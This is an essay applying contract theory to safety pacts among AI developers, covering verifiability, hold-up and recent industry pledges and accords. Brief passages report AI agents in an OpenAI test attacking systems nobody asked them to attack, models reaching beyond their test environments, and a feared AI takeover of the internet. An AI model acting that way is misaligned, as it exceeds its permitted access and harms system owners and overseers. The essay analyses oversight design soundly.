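# Observable and verifiable information in safety pacts between AI developers: what contract theory predicts

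## What is the difference between seeing a breach and proving it?

Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies how people write agreements when their interests differ and their information is imperfect. It distinguishes observable facts, which the parties to an agreement know, from verifiable facts, which one of them can also prove to a third party that decides disputes, such as a court, arbitrator, expert panel or regulator. Many facts are observable but not verifiable, and contract theorists expect this gap to affect both what people write into their agreements and what they can enforce.

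Agreements about AI safety have the same gap. Several frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, compete with one another. A safety measure that slows one of them down or costs it money may help a rival get ahead, so a developer may accept the measure only if its rivals do too. Such a mutual or conditional commitment is a pact, whether or not it has legal force. It might cover compute, which is the computing power a company uses to train, test or run its models, or model evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves.

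Suppose that two developers, North and South, each promise to spend 20% of their compute on safety work. A year later, South has hired some of North's researchers, who talk about how long they used to wait for chips. South's engineers also work out that North could hardly release new products as quickly as it does with a fifth of its chips reserved for something else. South concludes, correctly, that North spends only 10%, but it can't prove this in court. The recruits signed confidentiality agreements with North, and they remember waiting for chips but have no figures. The inference from North's products depends on guesses about North's efficiency, and North's experts would dispute every one of them.

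Facts about the pact can be private, observable or verifiable. A private fact is known to only one party, as when North's board has decided to cut the safety share to 5% next year and has told nobody outside the company. The current 10% share is observable because both companies know it. Whether North published a safety report by the date it promised is verifiable because anyone can look it up.

A private fact can become verifiable without a rival learning of it first. An auditor with access to North's records could establish the 10% even if South had never hired anyone. South's knowledge is also less certain than the word "observable" suggests. In the economists' models the parties see each other's conduct exactly, whereas South has only made a good inference that happens to be right.

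### What a judge can act on

Economists usually model contracts by listing the facts that a court can see and letting payments depend only on those facts. Bull and Watson (2002), in *Evidence Disclosure and Verifiability*, instead derive the list from evidence, pointing out that a court acts on what the parties submit to it. In their model, two parties sign a contract that specifies a payment for every possible set of documents. Something then happens that both parties see, called the state. Each party gives the court whichever of its documents it likes, and the court orders the payment that the contract specifies for the documents submitted.

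Bull and Watson use the example of a debt. Only a debtor who has paid can produce a receipt or a cancelled check. But any debtor can find a friend to swear that the debt was paid, and the creditor can find a colleague to swear that it wasn't. Bull and Watson call such testimony "cheap" because a party can get it whatever happened. Hard evidence is a document that exists in some states and not in others.

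The formal rule follows from this. Write D(a) for all the documents that the parties could produce between them in state a, and g(a) for the payment that results. Then:

if D(a) = D(b), then g(a) = g(b).

Two situations that leave the same evidence must lead to the same payment, whatever contract the parties write. With the same documents and the same contract, the parties face the same contest in court in both situations. One party's gain is the other's loss, and in such a contest every equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither side wants to depart) gives the same payments. The true situation therefore cannot affect the result. If North leaves identical documents whether it is at 20% or 10%, a clause that fines it $100 million for falling short will fine it in both cases or in neither.

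The evidence must differ depending on whether North kept its promise, but it also matters who holds the documents. Bull and Watson prove that a contract can leave North better off for keeping its promise only if North holds a document that exists when it has kept the promise and not when it has broken it, or South holds a document that exists when North has broken the promise and not when it has kept it. An internal memo ordering the cut to 10% is hard evidence, but North holds it and won't produce it. An auditor's certificate that only a company at 20% can obtain works because North will want to show it, and the pact can fine North whenever it fails to. Courts have long reasoned this way in some cases. In *State v. Simons* (1845), which Bull and Watson cite, the state accused a man of selling spirits without a license and offered no proof that he lacked one. The court took his failure to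 produce a license as proof enough.

American litigants can also demand documents from each other before trial, a process called discovery. In the model, if each side could force the other to hand over everything that existed, including the memo, any difference in the evidence would be enough. Bull and Watson doubt that courts can do this, because a judge who doesn't know what happened can't tell whether a company is hiding a memo or its rival has asked for one that never existed. They make an exception for kinds of document that the court knows must exist. Logs of which jobs ran on which chips are a plausible candidate, since a company could hardly run a large computing cluster without them. Even then, the parties could get the same effect by naming the logs in the pact and setting a penalty for not producing them.

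### Where the distinction came from

In the summer of 1983, the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart were wondering why one firm would buy another when it could sign a contract with it instead. Hart (2017) recalls in *Incomplete Contracts and Control* that, after ten days of work in Grossman's Chicago office, they realized they had been assuming complete contracts, which cover everything that could happen. Actual contracts are incomplete because they leave out some circumstances that matter to the parties. Someone must have the right to decide what happens in those circumstances, and Grossman and Hart concluded that ownership consists of this right.

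Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, modeled the idea with two managers who each invest in a shared venture. Each manager sees what the other has invested. But the investment may be something like the effort of setting up a well-functioning firm, which is "not verifiable (to third parties, such as the courts)", so their contract cannot depend on it. They can agree in advance only on who owns what, which affects how much each invests.

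In 1988, Hart and John Moore considered whether a court could learn a fact known to both parties by asking them. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström* (2016) describes their model, in which a buyer and a seller both learn costs and benefits that no court can check, and their contract may depend on what they report. Hart and Moore found that such reports could not in general restore the ideal outcome if the parties were free to renegotiate afterwards. Bengt Holmström, who shared the Academy's 2016 economics prize with Hart, is best known for work on a related case, in which an employer can't see an employee's effort but can tie pay to a result that a court could confirm.

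Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, complained that economists use "observable but nonverifiable" to convey more than its literal meaning, assuming also that the parties have no procedure for revealing what they both know. Implementation theory designs such procedures, and *Direct Implementation with Evidence* (2021) describes the field's central idea as making the observable state verifiable through the parties' own messages. The complaint is fair, so although South can't prove the 10% with ordinary evidence, some cleverer arrangement might still get the truth from the two companies.

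A fact that nobody can prove is also different from a term that nobody thought to write. Hart gives the example of a power plant that builds next to a coal mine and signs a long contract for coal. Ten years later, the plant finds that ash is the impurity that hurts it, but the contract has no term on ash. Both sides can see the omission, and a laboratory could presumably prove how much ash the coal contains. The problem is that the parties couldn't describe in advance what they would need. North and South could easily have both problems. "20%" is exact, but "safety work" is not, and training a model to refuse dangerous requests may also make it easier to sell. If the pact doesn't say whether such training counts, even perfect logs of every chip won't show whether North kept its word.

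### Verifiability as a matter of degree

Bull and Watson treat each document as either free to produce or impossible to produce. Most real evidence can be produced at some cost, and legal scholars tend to define verifiability in terms of that cost. *Harnessing Litigation by Contract Design* (Scott and Triantis, 2005) gives the usual definition, under which a fact is nonverifiable when proving it to a court costs more than it is worth in the contract. The paper goes on to question the predictions that economists draw from this definition. Under it, the same evidence might make North's 10% verifiable in a pact with a billion-dollar penalty but not in a pact with a small one. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018), which applies the theory to the goals people set for AI systems, likewise describes parties leaving out whatever enforcers can't verify "at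 reasonable cost".

A claim for breach loses value as the breach becomes harder to prove. Suppose the pact entitles South to $100 million if North falls short, and that suing costs South $5 million, win or lose. If South's chance of proving the breach is p, the claim is worth 100p − 5, in millions of dollars. For the same conduct by North, the claim is worth $85 million at a 90% chance of proof, $45 million at 50% and only $5 million at 10%. Below 5%, South loses money on average by suing. North's lawyers can make the same calculation, so the amount North would pay to settle out of court also falls as p falls.

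Deciders also make the opposite mistake. When North has kept its promise, they find a breach with probability q. North then expects to pay 100p million dollars if it breaks the promise and 100q million if it keeps it, so keeping the promise saves it 100(p − q) million. With p at 60% and q at 10%, the saving is $50 million. If q rises to 50%, the saving drops to $10 million, even though South wins just as often when North has broken the promise. Bull and Watson's rule is the limiting case in which the evidence is the same either way, so p equals q and the penalty gives North no reason to keep its promise. A perfectly verifiable fact would have p at 100% and q at zero, which never happens in a real dispute.

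These two numbers depend, among other things, on the standard of proof. Civil courts in the United States generally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, so if the recruits' testimony brings the judge to 45% confidence, South gets nothing, and at 55% it gets the full sum. Parties can shift this line by contract. Scott and Triantis draw attention to terms that allocate the burdens of litigation, and a pact could require North to show that it spent 20%. That would raise p, since North holds the records, but if the records are poor it would raise q as well. A sharp threshold also encourages fabrication, because a party whose case falls just short of it gains a great deal from a little invented evidence. Sanchirico and Triantis (2008), in *Evidentiary Arbitrage*, study these incentives and argue that contracting parties can sometimes turn fabrication to their advantage.

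The decider's expertise matters at least as much when the question is whether a given training run was safety research. A judge who can't tell will rely on expert witnesses paid by the parties. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a law paper, cites scholarship on the conscious and unconscious biases this creates, and on the bias from each side choosing the expert it likes best. A decider who already understood AI training would presumably make fewer mistakes in both directions.

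Proving a breach may harm rivals most by exposing their secrets. The logs that would settle the dispute also reveal how many chips North has and what it is training. Even if North had kept its promise, it might rather pay a settlement than let South's lawyers and experts read the logs. South also faces a risk, because its best evidence comes from people who owe North confidentiality, and if it calls them as witnesses, it may be accused of hiring them for North's secrets. By the cost test, a fact is unverifiable whenever proving it would give away secrets worth more than the claim, even if the records are complete and everyone agrees that they are accurate.

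## What have AI developers promised one another so far?

AI developers have made several public safety pledges since 2023, but none of the main ones is a legally binding contract between developers. Companies can keep their contracts secret, so the public record can't rule out a private one. Under American law, a contract usually needs an exchange, in which each side gives the other something, and terms definite enough for a court to tell whether someone broke them. The exchange can be one promise for another, as with North and South. In most of the real pledges, a company tells a government or the public what it will do, and no rival gives anything in return.

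The table reads each pledge as a lawyer might.

| Pledge | Made to | What would show whether a company kept it | Who decides | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, White House commitments: test models for dangerous capabilities and share safety information | US government and the public | Test results, if the company releases them | Nobody | No legal penalty |
| 2024, Seoul commitments: publish a safety policy and hold back models that are too risky | Governments and the public | The published policy, for the first promise only | Each company | No legal penalty |
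| 2026, Anthropic's statement: expects to slow or pause if rivals verifiably do | The public | Rivals' conduct, then Anthropic's | Anthropic | No legal penalty |
| September 2026, Anthropic's pledge: give outside evaluators employee-like access | The public | The evaluators' own account of their access | Nobody, though the evaluators can speak up | No legal penalty |
| September 2026, White House Accord: set up four layers of controls and audits | The president and arguably the other signatories | The existence of a team, an auditor and a board committee | An auditor judges the controls; nobody judges the pledge | No legal penalty |
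| November 2026, Anthropic's first steps toward rules it wants in law | The public | Depends on the step | Anthropic, unless a law passes | No legal penalty |

### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first set of commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that year and Apple followed in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). The companies promised to red-team their models, which means attacking them to find out what harm they could do. They also promised to share information about safety risks with other organizations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*. Of these promises, only the one to share information directly benefits a rival.

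The commitments were non-binding, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* notes that they covered only future "frontier models" superior to the systems then available. A company with a borderline model could therefore decide that its promise didn't apply, and nobody could overrule it.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies on how they would evaluate their models for severe risks and reduce those risks. Four more joined later. By March 2025, only twelve companies had published such a policy, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. At least eight of the twenty had therefore not published one, which anyone could check by counting the published policies.

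The Seoul companies' second promise can't be checked by counting. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* quotes Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, describing it as a commitment not to develop or deploy models whose risks the companies couldn't sufficiently reduce. Each company was also to publish its own way of measuring risk. So a company that went ahead with a dangerous model could say it had reduced the risk enough by its own measure, and an outsider who disagreed would have no agreed standard to cite.

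### Slowing down if rivals do

Anthropic said in 2026 that it would expect to slow or pause development if its rivals verifiably did the same. This is the only pledge in the table that explicitly depends on what competitors do, which makes it the closest to a pact, though it is still far from being a contract.

Anthropic said what it expects to do, which is a prediction about its own conduct, and courts generally treat predictions differently from promises. The statement also doesn't specify how much Anthropic would slow down, for how long, or which rivals would have to slow down first. A rival that slowed down would have no legal claim if Anthropic then continued at full speed.

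"Verifiably" presumably means that Anthropic would want good evidence, which it would judge itself, since no court or panel is involved. The condition protects Anthropic from a rival that only pretends to slow down. But a rival that really has slowed down gets nothing in return until it can show this, which may require opening its records to a competitor.

Even with perfect evidence, conditional promises may not lead anyone to slow down. Suppose North and South each say that they will slow down if the other does. Both keep their word if they both slow down, but also if neither does, because then neither condition is met. For both to slow down, one has to go first or they have to agree on a date.

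Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued for slowing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12. He gave two reasons. First, AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI, which he thought had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. Second, in a test gone wrong at OpenAI, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and he feared that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He wanted companies to take long enough to make their models safe, with outsiders confirming that they had, but he said this didn't mean halting training.

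His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety commitments.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as this is possible.

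Anthropic committed only to the first step. That commitment was immediate and didn't depend on what its rivals did, and Anthropic asked governments to require the same of other companies. It has since begun working with embedded evaluators, who can say whether they have the access it promised them. The second step doesn't specify a rate of progress or define "unchecked". Amodei also warned that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, is the obvious obstacle. The third step depends on governments, and no company can promise what they will do.

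Amodei wrote that the steps needn't happen strictly in order, though he also called the first one key to making any commitment on pace verifiable. Contract theory gives some support to the second claim, because limits that developers agreed to before letting evaluators in would depend mostly on what each company reported about itself.

Elon Musk of xAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay the same day. Contract lawyers look for an accepted offer, which is hard to find here. Amodei had proposed a plan and made one commitment without asking for anything in return. A leader's endorsement of the plan doesn't by itself commit the company to any of the steps. It may still matter, because a leader who has publicly praised a plan will find it more embarrassing to work against it.

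### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Seventeen days later, President Donald Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has some of the features that the earlier pledges lacked. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the company signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain that "super intelligence" here just means AI, because Trump had changed his preferred name for it. Amazon and Microsoft, which made the 2023 commitments, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

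The Accord covers companies that train and deploy frontier models. In Mascellino's account, they "should" set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release. The companies should also make sure that their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
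3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

Contract lawyers normally use "shall" or "will" for duties and "should" for advice. The signatories, however, committed to the measures whether or not they later became law, and agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, wrote two months later that the Accord "advocated similar steps across the industry", which sounds more like a recommendation than an obligation.

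An outsider could fairly easily check whether a company has an outside auditor, an internal team and a board committee, since the auditor could confirm all three. It is much harder to establish whether the controls work, and the Accord relies on the auditor for that. But the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and as Mascellino describes the four layers, none of them sends the findings to rivals or to a government agency. A bad audit could therefore end up as a document that only the company holds. In Bull and Watson's model, that kind of evidence won't help the other side.

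The term on hacking is different because the victim may have its own evidence, such as logs showing that a model broke into its systems. Before the signing, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond their test environments. If the term guarantees a result, one break-in would be a breach. If it only requires reasonable care, the victim's logs would settle very little, because the dispute would be about what the developer did beforehand.

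Much also depends on the outside auditors. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor calls for rules for auditors, to protect those who do the work properly from others who would undercut them.

The six companies arguably exchanged promises by signing the same page. But American courts generally won't enforce an agreement whose parties made clear that they wanted it to have no legal effect, and there is plenty of evidence of that here. The Accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it creates no legally binding rules. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. If Meta never hired an auditor, Google would have no realistic prospect of suing it over the Accord.

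None of the four layers limits how fast a company can develop its models. Yet many of the executives at the White House that day had called for a slowdown, according to PBS News' *Trump announces accord signed by top AI companies to 'self-police' development* (2026). Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

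### Asking for a law instead

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned to legislation and proposed five principles: risk assessment requirements, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier of AI. Unlike the voluntary pledges, a law could provide a regulator or court to decide disputes and a penalty for breach. It would also bind companies that had promised nothing, so no developer would need to make its own restraint depend on a rival's. But a law would still have to name something the regulator could measure. A speed limit based on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first training stage, would work only if the loss tracked the danger.

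In the meantime, Anthropic has taken what Amodei calls first steps toward following the framework voluntarily, and he hopes to formalize them over time. He also wrote that pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable, but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Because this promise depends on what Anthropic privately believes, a rival could never prove that Anthropic had broken it.

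His view of pausing is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that it would expect to slow or pause if rivals did. The two are consistent if he thinks rivals will never verifiably pause. But then Anthropic commits itself to very little by making the statement, and a rival thinking about pausing first would have reason to discount it.

Amodei describes one penalty that works without a court. He tells recruits who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This can work only for practices that recruits know about. They can easily learn that a company has let in outside evaluators, but will find it harder to learn what share of its compute goes to safety.

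### Which promises come with conditions

Outsiders can most easily check terms that require something to exist, such as a published policy, an evaluator with a staff pass, an auditor or a board committee. A company can provide any of these without losing much ground to its rivals, which may be why it will promise them unconditionally. Hiring an auditor when rivals don't costs some money and risks some embarrassment, but a company that slows down alone may lose its customers and its lead.

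The promises about pace look quite different. One depends on what rivals do, the others are proposals for governments or the whole industry, and none includes a number. Antitrust law may explain the vagueness. Competitors who agree on how fast to develop their products risk an antitrust case, and the more exact and conditional their promises to one another are, the more those promises look like such an agreement. We therefore can't tell from vague wording alone whether a company has no intention of slowing down or would gladly do so but is wary of the legal risk.

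## What does contract theory predict when a promise cannot be proved?

Contract theory offers a second explanation, besides antitrust law, for the vague promises about pace. A precise promise is worth little to a rival who couldn't prove a breach, so neither side has much reason to bargain for one. Economists also expect each party in this situation to invest too little in anything whose benefits it will have to share.

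### The hold-up problem

Schmitz (2001), in *The Hold-Up Problem and Incomplete Contracts*, surveys the usual model, which runs in four steps:

1. A buyer and a seller meet, and they may sign a contract.
2. The seller invests in something that suits this buyer in particular.
3. Both of them see what the good is now worth to the buyer and what it will cost the seller to supply.
4. They bargain over the price and trade.

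Economists often assume that the two sides split the gain from trade equally. Suppose a supplier can make a part worth $1.5 million more to one carmaker by spending $1 million on its design. Together, the two companies would gain $500,000. But they bargain after the supplier has spent the money, so an equal split gives the supplier only $750,000, half of the extra value. The supplier foresees this and doesn't do the work. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

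If a court could verify the design work, a contract could solve the problem by requiring it. If a court could measure the part's value to the carmaker, the contract could instead pay the supplier that full value, with an upfront fee to the carmaker to make the deal fair. Hold-up arises when both companies can see the work and the part's value but neither can prove them in court. It also depends on bargaining power. A supplier able to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer would collect the full $1.5 million, and would invest.

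### Safety spending in numbers

North and South have a similar problem with safety. Let s be a developer's level of safety spending. The cost is s²/2, which grows faster than s because each additional chip is taken from a more profitable use. The spending brings the developer 2s, say from fewer failures and more trusting customers, and brings its rival 3s, because an accident at one company can harm or discredit the others. The figures are invented, but the pattern would be the same whenever the rival gains something.

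Suppose first that the rival gets its 3s automatically. Acting alone, North picks the s that maximizes 2s − s²/2. One more unit brings it 2 and costs it about s, so it stops at s = 2. If the companies chose together, they would also count the rival's benefit and maximize 5s − s²/2, which gives s = 5. When both choose s = 2, each gets 4 from its own spending and 6 from its rival's, and pays 2, which leaves 8. When both choose s = 5, each is left with 10 + 15 − 12.5 = 12.5. Without an agreement, each developer is 4.5 worse off.

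The gap between 2 and 5 is an ordinary spillover. Each company ignores how its choice affects the other, and would do so even if every chip were on the public record. If a court could establish s, the companies could sign a pact for 5 each. A developer that dropped back to 2 while its rival stayed at 5 would get 4 + 15 − 2 = 17 instead of 12.5, so any certain fine above 4.5 would remove the temptation. Without proof there is no fine, each expects the other to drop back, and both end up with 8 instead of 12.5. The spillover causes this loss of 4.5 each, and a pact cannot recover it because s cannot be proved.

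This version has no hold-up, because South has already received its benefit and won't pay for it afterwards. Hold-up appears when North can withhold the benefit. Suppose North's spending produces a tool for testing models, which is worth 3s to South if North hands it over and nothing to South otherwise. The two bargain and split the 3s equally, so North now maximizes 3.5s − s²/2 and spends 3.5, which is still less than 5. Going from 3.5 to 5 would bring the two companies 7.5 in total and cost North 6.375, but North would collect only 5.25 of the 7.5.

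| Arrangement between North and South | Spending by each | Gain to each |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits spill over, and nobody can prove spending | 2 | 8 |
| Each can withhold its tool and sells it afterwards | 3.5 | 11.375 |
| A court can prove spending, and a pact requires 5 | 5 | 12.5 |

### When a contract adds nothing

A simple contract can sometimes solve the hold-up problem even when the court cannot see the investment. Itoh and Morita (2011), in *Formal Contracts, Relational Contracts, and the Threat-Point Effect*, credit Edlin and Reichelstein with showing this in 1996 for "selfish" investments, which benefit the investor, such as a seller finding a cheaper way to make its product. A seller who has promised delivery at a fixed price keeps what it saves, so it has good reason to look for savings.

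Che and Hausch (1999), in *Cooperative Investments and the Value of Contracting*, studied investments that benefit the other side, as when a seller improves the quality of what the buyer gets. They found that if the parties can't commit not to renegotiate, they do just as well by signing nothing and bargaining later as by signing a contract.

North's testing tool shows why. Suppose the companies sign a pact that requires North to hand over whatever tool it develops for a fixed fee. North gets the same fee however good the tool is, so it has no reason to spend more than the 2 it would spend for its own sake. Without the pact it would spend 3.5, because a better tool would fetch a higher price. So a promise to share safety research, though it sounds cooperative, would reduce the amount of research done. Che and Hausch's result also covers much more complicated contracts, including ones that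 depend on what the parties report to a court.

The result holds whatever the parties' bargaining strengths if each one's investment benefits only the other. If the investments also benefit the investor but are still cooperative enough, it holds for a middle range of bargaining strengths. Itoh and Morita, who set out these conditions, assume that the court can see deliveries and payments but nothing about the investment or its value. They also assume that the parties deal once and that investing doesn't change what the investor could earn elsewhere.

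Safety spending fits some of these conditions well. North keeps its own 2s whether or not it hands over the tool, so everything at stake in the bargain goes to South, as the result requires. Two companies also cannot easily rule out renegotiation, since they can always meet and amend what they signed. This condition matters because parties who can rule out renegotiation have schemes that reach the efficient outcome, as Che and Hausch report in their 1997 working paper on the same question.

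The condition about the court is more doubtful. Itoh and Morita cite Stremitzer (2010), in which a contract that sets a minimum quality restores efficient investment if the court can tell whether the product meets the minimum. A pact could require a testing tool to find nine out of ten flaws that an outsider had planted in a model. A court could check that result, even though it doesn't measure how much North spent.

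*Contract Damages and Cooperative Investments* (Che and Chung, 1999) compares the damages that a court might award after a breach. Expectation damages, which put the victim where it would have been had the other side performed, led to no cooperative investment. Reliance damages, which repay what the victim spent because it trusted the contract, performed best, and they reached the efficient outcome when the parties could renegotiate. Under reliance damages, a developer that left a safety pact would reimburse its rivals' safety spending. The court would have to verify that spending. The rivals would have reason to show their records, but also to exaggerate them, so the records would need an audit.

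The assumption of a single deal fits worst, because developers fund safety work year after year. Che and Sákovics (2004), in *A Dynamic Theory of Holdup*, found that the usual conclusions change dramatically once parties can keep investing until they agree on terms. Itoh and Morita similarly conclude that when partners trade repeatedly, a contract can help even with purely cooperative investment if investing makes the investor worse off elsewhere. In their example, a seller prints one customer's logo on a batch of pens, which makes the pens less valuable to other customers. The customer may have informally promised to reward the printing, but it is now tempted to offer a low price because the seller would get less from anyone else. A formal fixed price removes that part of the temptation, so the parties have to rely on trust for a smaller promise.

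A developer that has moved chips from products to safety may be in the pen seller's position, because it has fallen behind and its rivals can drive a harder bargain with it. On this reasoning, a pact should fix in advance what a developer will get for its safety results, no matter how weak its bargaining position is when it hands them over. The pact should leave any reward for extra effort to an informal understanding.

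When benefits spill over automatically, as I expect they do with most accident prevention, the parties have even fewer ways to hold each other to a promise, because there is no delivery for a court to enforce and nothing for North to withhold.

### What a pact could contain instead

If the parties can't enforce a term, theorists expect them to omit it or replace it with something provable. A pact between North and South would therefore avoid the term "adequate safety work" and might instead use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they care about, such as chip-hours spent on a list of approved projects. Each company would have a reason to do well on the proxy whether or not its models became safer.

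Decision rights are the other substitute. A contract that can't specify what a company must do can still assign the right to decide, which is what Grossman and Hart concluded about ownership. Tirole gives an example in which a research unit tries to produce an innovation for a single user. If the user will own any patent, the unit makes the minimum effort. If the unit will own it, the unit works harder because it can bargain for half of the innovation's value. A court can enforce either arrangement by checking who holds the patent, without measuring effort.

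The same goes for the testing tool, since North and South each spend more if they own their results than if the other may use them for free. Free sharing may still be right for discoveries a company has already made, because the money is already spent and wider use costs little.

Hart and Moore extended the theory in 1990, arguing that assets that are useless apart should have the same owner. In Tirole's example, an innovation needs the consent of three parties instead of two, so the innovator's share may fall from a half to a third. If a separate institute held test data without which North's tool didn't work, North would expect a third of the 3s and spend 3 instead of 3.5. Each extra body whose permission a developer needs to sell its safety work similarly reduces the developer's incentive to invest in that work.

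For a pact, the most useful rights are probably access, veto and exit. A right of access lets an outsider enter, look at records and talk to staff. A judge could easily tell whether North had refused entry, even if the judge couldn't tell whether North's safety work was good enough. Refusing entry is itself a breach, so the pact can penalize it without anyone proving what the outsider would have found.

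A veto would let its holder delay a training run or a release without having to prove that it was dangerous. The court would need to know only that the holder had objected and that the company went ahead. But a rival shouldn't hold the veto, because once North had spent heavily on its new model, South could demand something in return for its consent. That would be another hold-up problem, this time over products. The holder should be somebody who gains nothing from delay, such as a panel or a regulator.

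Aghion and Bolton suggested a refinement in a 1992 study of how investors and entrepreneurs share control of a firm. Control can pass from one to the other after a verifiable event, even though the event is only a rough sign of what matters. A pact could give a panel the veto only after a missed audit or a break-in by one of the company's models, without requiring proof that the company was careless.

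A right of exit lets South stop complying when it believes that North has cheated, without having to convince anyone else. Suppose both have promised 5 and North drops to 2. South gets 10 + 6 − 12.5 = 3.5 if it keeps its promise. If it leaves and spends 2, it gets 8, and North's payoff falls from 17 to 8. Compared with complying, North gains 4.5 in the year it cheats and loses 4.5 in every later year that the pact would have lasted. But South may be wrong about the cheating. A notice period of a few months, during which North could open its records, would prevent some mistaken exits, though South would keep paying to comply in the meantime.

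Theorists also expect agreements to leave room for change. *The Law and Economics of Incomplete Contracts* describes parties who write simple contracts and plan to renegotiate once they know how events have turned out, which they can do only if reputation or repeated dealing keeps them honest. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list planned renegotiation as one reason to leave a contract incomplete even when the parties could have written more. In a pact, this would mean a date for revising the list of safety work and a rule for what applies if the parties don't agree.

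The rule for rewriting a contract affects what the parties tell one another. *Iterated Revelation* (Piermont, 2024) describes an investor relying on a broker who knows of risks and investments that the investor has never thought of. In one example, the broker gets a payoff of 2 by keeping quiet, but only 1 by speaking up if the investor is then free to rewrite the contract. The broker therefore says nothing, even though another contract would make both better off. The solution is for the old contract to stand until the broker accepts a new one. A developer that discovers a danger missing from the pact's list is in the same position as the broker. It will report the danger more readily if doing so can't leave it with worse terms. The drawback is that the developer can bargain for something in exchange for its knowledge.

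### Can the parties contract around missing proof?

The main objection to this theory is that intelligent parties can get around the gap. In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999), Maskin and Tirole point out that economists assume the parties can forecast what they stand to gain, since otherwise they couldn't decide how much to invest. The parties could then write a contract about gains and losses and fill in the physical details once they know them. Maskin and Tirole prove that, under certain conditions, the parties do as well as they would if they could describe the future in advance.

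North and South could use a simple contract of this kind. South can buy North's tool for 15 or decline it, and if South declines, North is barred from ever selling it the tool. If North spends 5, the tool is worth 15 to South, which is just enough for South to buy it. If North spends any less, South will decline, so North spends 5. With a matching option on South's tool, the payments cancel out and each company ends up with the full 12.5. The contract does not describe the tool, and courts do not have to value it. More elaborate procedures, in which the parties report what they know, apply the same idea to harder cases.

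The option fails if the two sides can renegotiate. South can decline a tool worth 15 and then propose a new deal, and North, which has already spent its money, will settle for 7.5. Because North foresees this, it spends 3.5. Tirole shows that in his research example the user can always get half of the innovation's value by declining and renegotiating, so no contract can give the researcher more than the other half.

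Maskin and Tirole reply that rational parties should be able to bind themselves. People already set up trusts that they can't revoke. Two companies could register their contract publicly and have an arbitrator carry it out. They could also agree that whoever produces evidence of a later side deal collects a large penalty from the other, so neither would dare sign one. Tirole imagines a defender of the theory answering that courts won't block a new deal that both sides want, and a critic replying that courts jail people even when it is too late for jail to do any good.

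Such a commitment would be unusually hard to keep in a safety pact. To enforce the option, the arbitrator would have to stop South from using a tool that makes its models safer, after the money to build it had been spent. Governments and the public would press both companies to make a deal, and the companies would know this when they signed. Maskin and Tirole also prove that renegotiation needn't matter if the parties are at least slightly averse to risk and can threaten unlimited penalties, but no company can pay an unlimited penalty.

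Hart and Moore (1999), in *Foundations of incomplete contracts*, answered the criticism with a model meant to put the theory on a rigorous footing. Segal (1999) considered parties who know that one of many possible trades will turn out to be worthwhile but not which one. If they can't rule out renegotiation, the benefit of the best contract they can write shrinks as the number of possible trades grows, until it is hardly better than having no contract beforehand. Safety work looks much like this, because a developer could list hundreds of measures today, but nobody knows which of them next year's models will need. The critics accepted part of the theory. Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, calls its insights into ownership valuable and disputes only its foundations.

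The objection also assumes that the parties agree on the odds and that both learn what happened. If North thinks its safety work is worth 3s to South but South's executives think it is worth almost nothing, an option at 15 would never be used. Maskin and Tirole acknowledge that shared beliefs are a strong assumption, but conjecture that their theorem would hold without it.

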